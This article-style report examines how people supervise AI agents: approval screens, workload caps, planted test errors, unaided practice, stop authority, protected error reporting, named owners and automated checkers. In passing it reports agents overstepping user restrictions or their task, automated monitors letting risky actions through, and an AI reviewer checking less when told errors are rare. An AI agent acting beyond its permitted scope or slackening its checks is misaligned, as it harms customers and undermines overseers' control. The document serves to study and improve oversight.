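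### What people wanted after trying the job

Faas and colleagues held four workshops, in groups of three, for twelve people who had graded tests before. In one session, the participants supervised an AI by checking the points it had given to students' answers. In the next, they made a paper mock-up of the screen they would have liked for this task.

Most participants began by checking every answer, the frustrating approach described earlier. One said the layout of the answers had led them back to old grading habits. Some felt so responsible for errors that they would have finished the job at the weekend. The experience depended partly on the goal people chose. One participant looked for students whom the AI might wrongly fail, and found the work more satisfying than the rest of the group. Another looked for undeserved points and felt bad about taking them away.

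Faas and colleagues identified four needs among participants: to know their role and responsibilities, to understand the AI's strengths and weaknesses, to contribute something that mattered, and to have contact with others doing the same work. The researchers combined these needs with the SMART model to draw up twelve points for designers to consider, such as variety, feedback and choice of method.

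With a few of these changes, a worker at the kettle shop would no longer face one long queue. Refusals close to the return deadline would appear in a separate group, because mistakes there are most likely to cost a customer money. Individual cases would have no "approve" button, because two of the four groups found that such buttons tempted them to redo the AI's work. A worker who found a wrong date could ask the agent to reassess every similar case and see how many results changed. Workers could also save odd cases to discuss with colleagues, using a feature that one group of students called the "Board of Shame".

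Each change has a drawback. Several participants wanted to start with the answers the AI was least sure about, but that order wouldn't put a confident mistake at the top of the list, such as a refusal based on counting from the wrong date. Some wanted a human-like AI to talk to, which Faas and colleagues warn could bias the supervisor. The mock-ups were on paper, so the study can't show whether people using them would catch more errors.

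### Five changes and how well researchers have tested them

| Change | Tested with AI agents? | Used elsewhere | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer and better-chosen approvals | Yes, in short experiments | Computer security warnings | Slower decisions, and more refusals of harmless actions |
| A cap on cases or agents | Only proposed | Air traffic control | More staff, or less use of the agent |
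| Planted errors | Yes, to measure attention but not to improve it | Airport security screening | Checking time and more surveillance |
| Regular unaided work | Only proposed | Aviation | Less time for checking |
| Authority to stop the agent without penalty | Only proposed | Aviation | Needless stops |

### Fewer and better-chosen approvals

An approval request is useful only if the person who gets it has time to read it and can tell what the proposed action will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files and finds that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the request showed a command but not its effect on the files.

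A designer can reduce the number of requests by sorting actions by how much harm they could do and whether anyone could undo it. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a system that always blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also recommends relaxing the requirements once an agent has proved reliable. At the kettle shop, the agent might pay small refunds by itself but ask before refusing anyone within a week of the deadline.

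The information shown in an agent's request also affects supervision. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one, the agent asks to send a file to an approved auditor. The request looks harmless, but the user had allowed only totals and the agent had built the file from raw invoices.

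People approved 55% of the unsafe requests when they saw only a short description, 43% when they saw the exact details of the action, and 33% when they saw the user's original restriction and a log of every earlier step. The best screen contained the same facts as the log but combined the relevant steps into one statement of what the action would do. People approved 24% of the unsafe requests when they used that screen.

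The last improvement could be due to chance, but the overall fall is large. However, the typical decision took 33 seconds with the best screen, compared with 16 with the short description, and people rejected 14% of the harmless requests instead of 8%. Half of the requests were unsafe, so the volunteers had more reason to be suspicious than a worker whose agent is right 98% of the time.

Asking people for approval less often does not by itself make them more careful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people supervise a simulated assistant that took 18 actions in a day, seven of which went beyond its task. Some approved each action individually. Others first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

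The rules cut the average number of requests from 18 to about 11, but people who wrote them blocked only 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% for people who reviewed each action individually. The rule writers had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which put off most of the decisions, and they usually approved the requests that followed. Perhaps having written a rule made them feel protected. Yan assigned some later participants only to the rules group, so assignment was not fully random.

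Requiring too much approval also creates risks. In *AI tests the limits of enterprise security governance*, Markovic (2026) describes interviews that Amazon's cloud division, AWS, held with 154 executives. Some teams stop asking for permission when they have to wait a month for approval to run a two-week experiment.

### A cap on cases or agents

Capping the number of agents each supervisor oversees gives the supervisor enough time to check their work. Air traffic control services similarly limit how many aircraft can enter one controller's area. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) reviews research on people who supervise several machines remotely, and concludes that the time available to step in is one of the best predictors of whether they take over successfully, and often matters more than experience.

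In the earlier example, the agent makes 300 proposals a day, six of them wrong, and one worker can check 80. If the employer capped each worker's load at 80, it would need almost four workers, who would catch 5.4 of the six errors instead of 1.44 and prevent a further $3,960 of harm a day. But an employer that bears only a fifth of the harm gains little from extra checkers, so it may not adopt a cap unless a union or a regulator insists. Instead of hiring, the employer could also meet the cap by keeping one worker and giving the agent only 80 cases a day.

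The right number of agents per person is harder to determine. Long, Shi and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 experienced developers for *ParallelPilot*, and most of them chose to run two to four coding agents at once. Their choice doesn't establish how many agents they could supervise safely.

The researchers then built a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention, and tested it with 16 developers. With it, the developers completed tasks 63% faster and, at their busiest, supervised about one more agent. They did not feel significantly more in control or more successful at redirecting the agents. An employer that looked only at the speed might raise the cap, even though the developers might be no better at judging the extra work.

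Limiting how many cases a worker checks is probably fairer than limiting how many agents they supervise, because one agent can produce more work than five others. Even then, a hundred simple refunds may take less time to check than ten disputed ones, so the employer would have to measure how long a proper check takes.

### Planted errors

Many airport X-ray machines occasionally add a fake image of a weapon to the scan of a real bag, then show the screener whether they spotted it. An employer could test workers who supervise an AI agent in the same way, by adding a wrong refusal to the decisions they review and making sure it never reaches a customer.

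Activity records and self-assessments can miss whether supervisors are good at finding defects. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people who supervised coding agents. They ran tests and inspected the output but did not produce the evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident whether or not they were good at finding the defects in a task.

In a study of 1,053 paid testers of its coding agent, Anthropic replaced one approval request partway through a session with a clearly dangerous command that could not actually run. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so people at work may do better, but the drop is still strong evidence that long runs of requests wear down attention.

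Planted errors might also improve checking by making errors less rare. In a laboratory version of baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe's team found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback helped people keep finding targets afterwards, when targets were rare. It is unknown whether this works for people who check an agent's decisions.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a worker who misses a planted test error could be given a break, a different task or retraining. They also warn that this is workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to evaluate workers. The results would be a poor basis for discipline. If an employer planted two errors a day for 20 working days, a worker who catches 90% of errors would find 36 of the 40 on average, but could easily find anywhere from 32 to 40, so one month's score could make a good worker look careless. Limits like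 those some unions have negotiated on monitored calls could reduce this risk.

Planted errors can also test how the employer has set up the work, not just an individual worker. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies insert flaws throughout their agents' work and measure how many get past both the automated monitors and the people. If most workers miss the same flaw, the screen or the workload is a more likely cause than carelessness.

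### Regular unaided work

Supervisors can keep their skills by doing some of the work themselves, as the Taobao workers did. Mitchell and colleagues propose regular exercises without AI, and moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has encouraged airlines since 2013 to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable.

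Evidence from pilots suggests that the kind of practice matters. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a simulator with some of the automation switched off. Their hand-flying was mostly still good, even when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. A service worker may likewise remember how to issue a refund but get slower at noticing that an order is odd. Practice should therefore include handling difficult cases from beginning to end.

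In the earlier example, half a day of unaided work a week would use a tenth of the worker's checking time. They would miss about 0.14 more errors a day, which would do $144 of harm. But they would complete some cases themselves and might get better at spotting errors in the rest. The loss is immediate and easy to count, while the benefit may take months to appear, so a manager under pressure is likely to cancel the unaided work first.

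### Authority to stop the agent

A supervisor may avoid using a stop button because every stop delays customers and needs an explanation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that a person has meaningful control only if they get the right evidence before the action takes effect and their decision can stop it. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove output targets that discourage scrutiny and bar people from overseeing an agent if they benefit from approving its work.

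Many airlines promise not to punish a pilot who abandons a landing and goes around for another attempt. Yet the Flight Safety Foundation has estimated that pilots go around on only about 3% of the unstable approaches where company rules call for it. Such a promise is evidently not enough to get people to stop when stopping is inconvenient and continuing nearly always works.

If stopping an agent never counted against workers, those who fear blame for missed errors might stop it too often, just as they may escalate too many cases. The employer would also have to reduce that blame, by holding workers responsible for checking carefully instead of for every error that gets through. It could also let workers put one case on hold for a colleague while the agent continues with the others.

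### Protected error reporting

Supervisors also know about errors that nobody else has noticed, and aviation has a way of getting people to report such errors. In December 1974, an airline crew approaching Washington misunderstood when they could descend and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after the same misunderstanding. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the other airline.

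Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation have been able to report such events to NASA, which does not regulate or employ them. NASA removes the names and publishes warnings about hazards. The FAA cannot use the reports to punish people, except in cases of accidents or crimes. If it learns of a violation in another way, it will not fine the person or suspend their licence provided that:

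- they reported the event within ten days
- the violation was not deliberate
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence
- the FAA has not found them in violation in the past five years.

The FAA can still record the violation, and this protection does not bind the person's employer. Many airlines therefore have separate agreements with the FAA, and often with a union, that stop the airline from using a report to discipline an employee.

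A system that doesn't penalise workers for reporting their own errors yields information because it makes speaking up less risky. Suppose a worker realises that they approved a wrong refusal yesterday. If there is a 5% chance that the manager will find out, and being found out would cost the worker $100, silence has an expected cost of $5. Reporting the error would cost $100 for certain. Only a very conscientious worker would report it, even though the report might reveal that the agent has been counting from the wrong date for every customer. If the report carries no penalty, the worker can only gain from making it.

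Protected reports cannot show how often errors happen, because people choose whether to report and cannot report errors they never noticed. Reports are also hard to keep anonymous in a team of five. Passi and Singh recommend that deployers set up clear procedures for reporting agents' failures and allow independent review. Judging by the aviation system, someone other than the worker's manager should receive the reports.

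### Should every agent have a named owner?

Some companies want to be able to trace everything an agent does to a person. Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, calls this "accountability end to end". According to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, Amazon gives each agent its own identity, and its logs record which agent acted and on whose behalf. For example, an engineer who deploys an agent has to answer for it if a script of the agent's own making takes down a service.

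Supporters have a good argument that work without an owner goes unchecked. An agent may keep permissions it no longer needs, or rely on an internal page that nobody updates, because everyone assumes that fixing the problem is someone else's job. One participant in the grading workshops similarly said that a person has to answer for a grade because the AI cannot.

Critics reply that an agent's named owner can become an "accountability sponge", someone who absorbs the blame for its errors. An employer could comply with a rule requiring named owners by listing a service worker as the owner of an agent that the worker did not choose and cannot change. Passi and Singh, who use the term "liability sponge", argue that organisations should assign oversight only to people with the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

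The supporters are right when the agent's owner decided to use it, can restrict it or switch it off, and has the time and records to see what it does. Brandwine's example meets most of these conditions, since an engineer who deploys an agent usually has some control over its access. The critics are right when the employer makes those decisions and gives the owner more output than they can read. At the kettle shop, the agent's owner should therefore be the manager who sets the returns rules and the number of cases per worker, and the worker would answer only for the checks they had time to make.

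Even a suitable owner should not be the only person who checks the agent, because an owner whose bonus depends on the agent's output has a reason to overlook its mistakes. The agent also needs a new owner when its current one changes jobs, or the log will eventually list someone who no longer has access.

An employer could test whether owners help by assigning them to some agents at random and comparing how quickly people fixed faults in agents with and without owners. It would also have to record whom managers disciplined, since having owners could speed up repairs but also lead managers to discipline workers who had done nothing wrong.

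### Replacing routine human review

Brandwine also argues that people are too inconsistent to approve one action after another. They start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, accepts his point about psychology but points out that Amazon sells services for running agents, and can sell more of these services if customers do not need a person to approve every step.

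Anthropic's experiment with the dangerous command supports Brandwine. Its automated check blocked 89.0% of the commands, while the testers rejected 13.6%. The testers caught only six commands that the software missed, so using both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%. For simple requests like these, a person who approves every action adds very little protection but can still be blamed for errors.

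Automated checks also miss problems, especially when an agent goes too far while trying to help. Anthropic reports that an earlier version of the software let through 17% of 52 real actions of this kind. It often detected the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes themselves. An engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* runs three or four agents at once with automated checks, but personally reviews their work when it affects other teams.

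An AI reviewer, like a complacent human one, can check less when it is told that errors are rare. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), an AI model looked for errors in drafts about companies' accounts. It looked up about seven fewer figures per draft when the researchers told it that the error rate was 3% instead of the true 30%. An employer that tells its checking software that the agent is reliable may therefore get less checking.

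*AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents* (Mzekandaba, 2026) describes Greenlight, an Amazon service launched in December 2026 that translates a company's rules into mathematical logic and proves whether an agent's actions comply. Unlike a tired reviewer, Greenlight applies a rule the same way every time. But if the rule wrongly counts the return period from the order date, Greenlight will enforce that mistake on every customer. It can also infer rules from an agent's past actions, so it might turn an old error into a rule unless a person who knows the returns policy reviews the inferred rules.

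Amazon still uses human reviewers. The Decoder reports in *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* that, after a series of outages, the company required junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. This could fit with Brandwine's argument if the senior engineers review only a few important changes, but if they review dozens a day, they will have the same problem as the nurses Brandwine describes.

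Catching errors is only one role of people in the loop. A 2023 law article by Crootof, Kaminski and Price, also called *Humans in the Loop*, lists others, including protecting people's dignity and providing accountability. A customer who was refused a refund may want a person to listen and explain, even if software would reach the same decision. That person needs the authority to reverse the refusal but does not need to have approved it.
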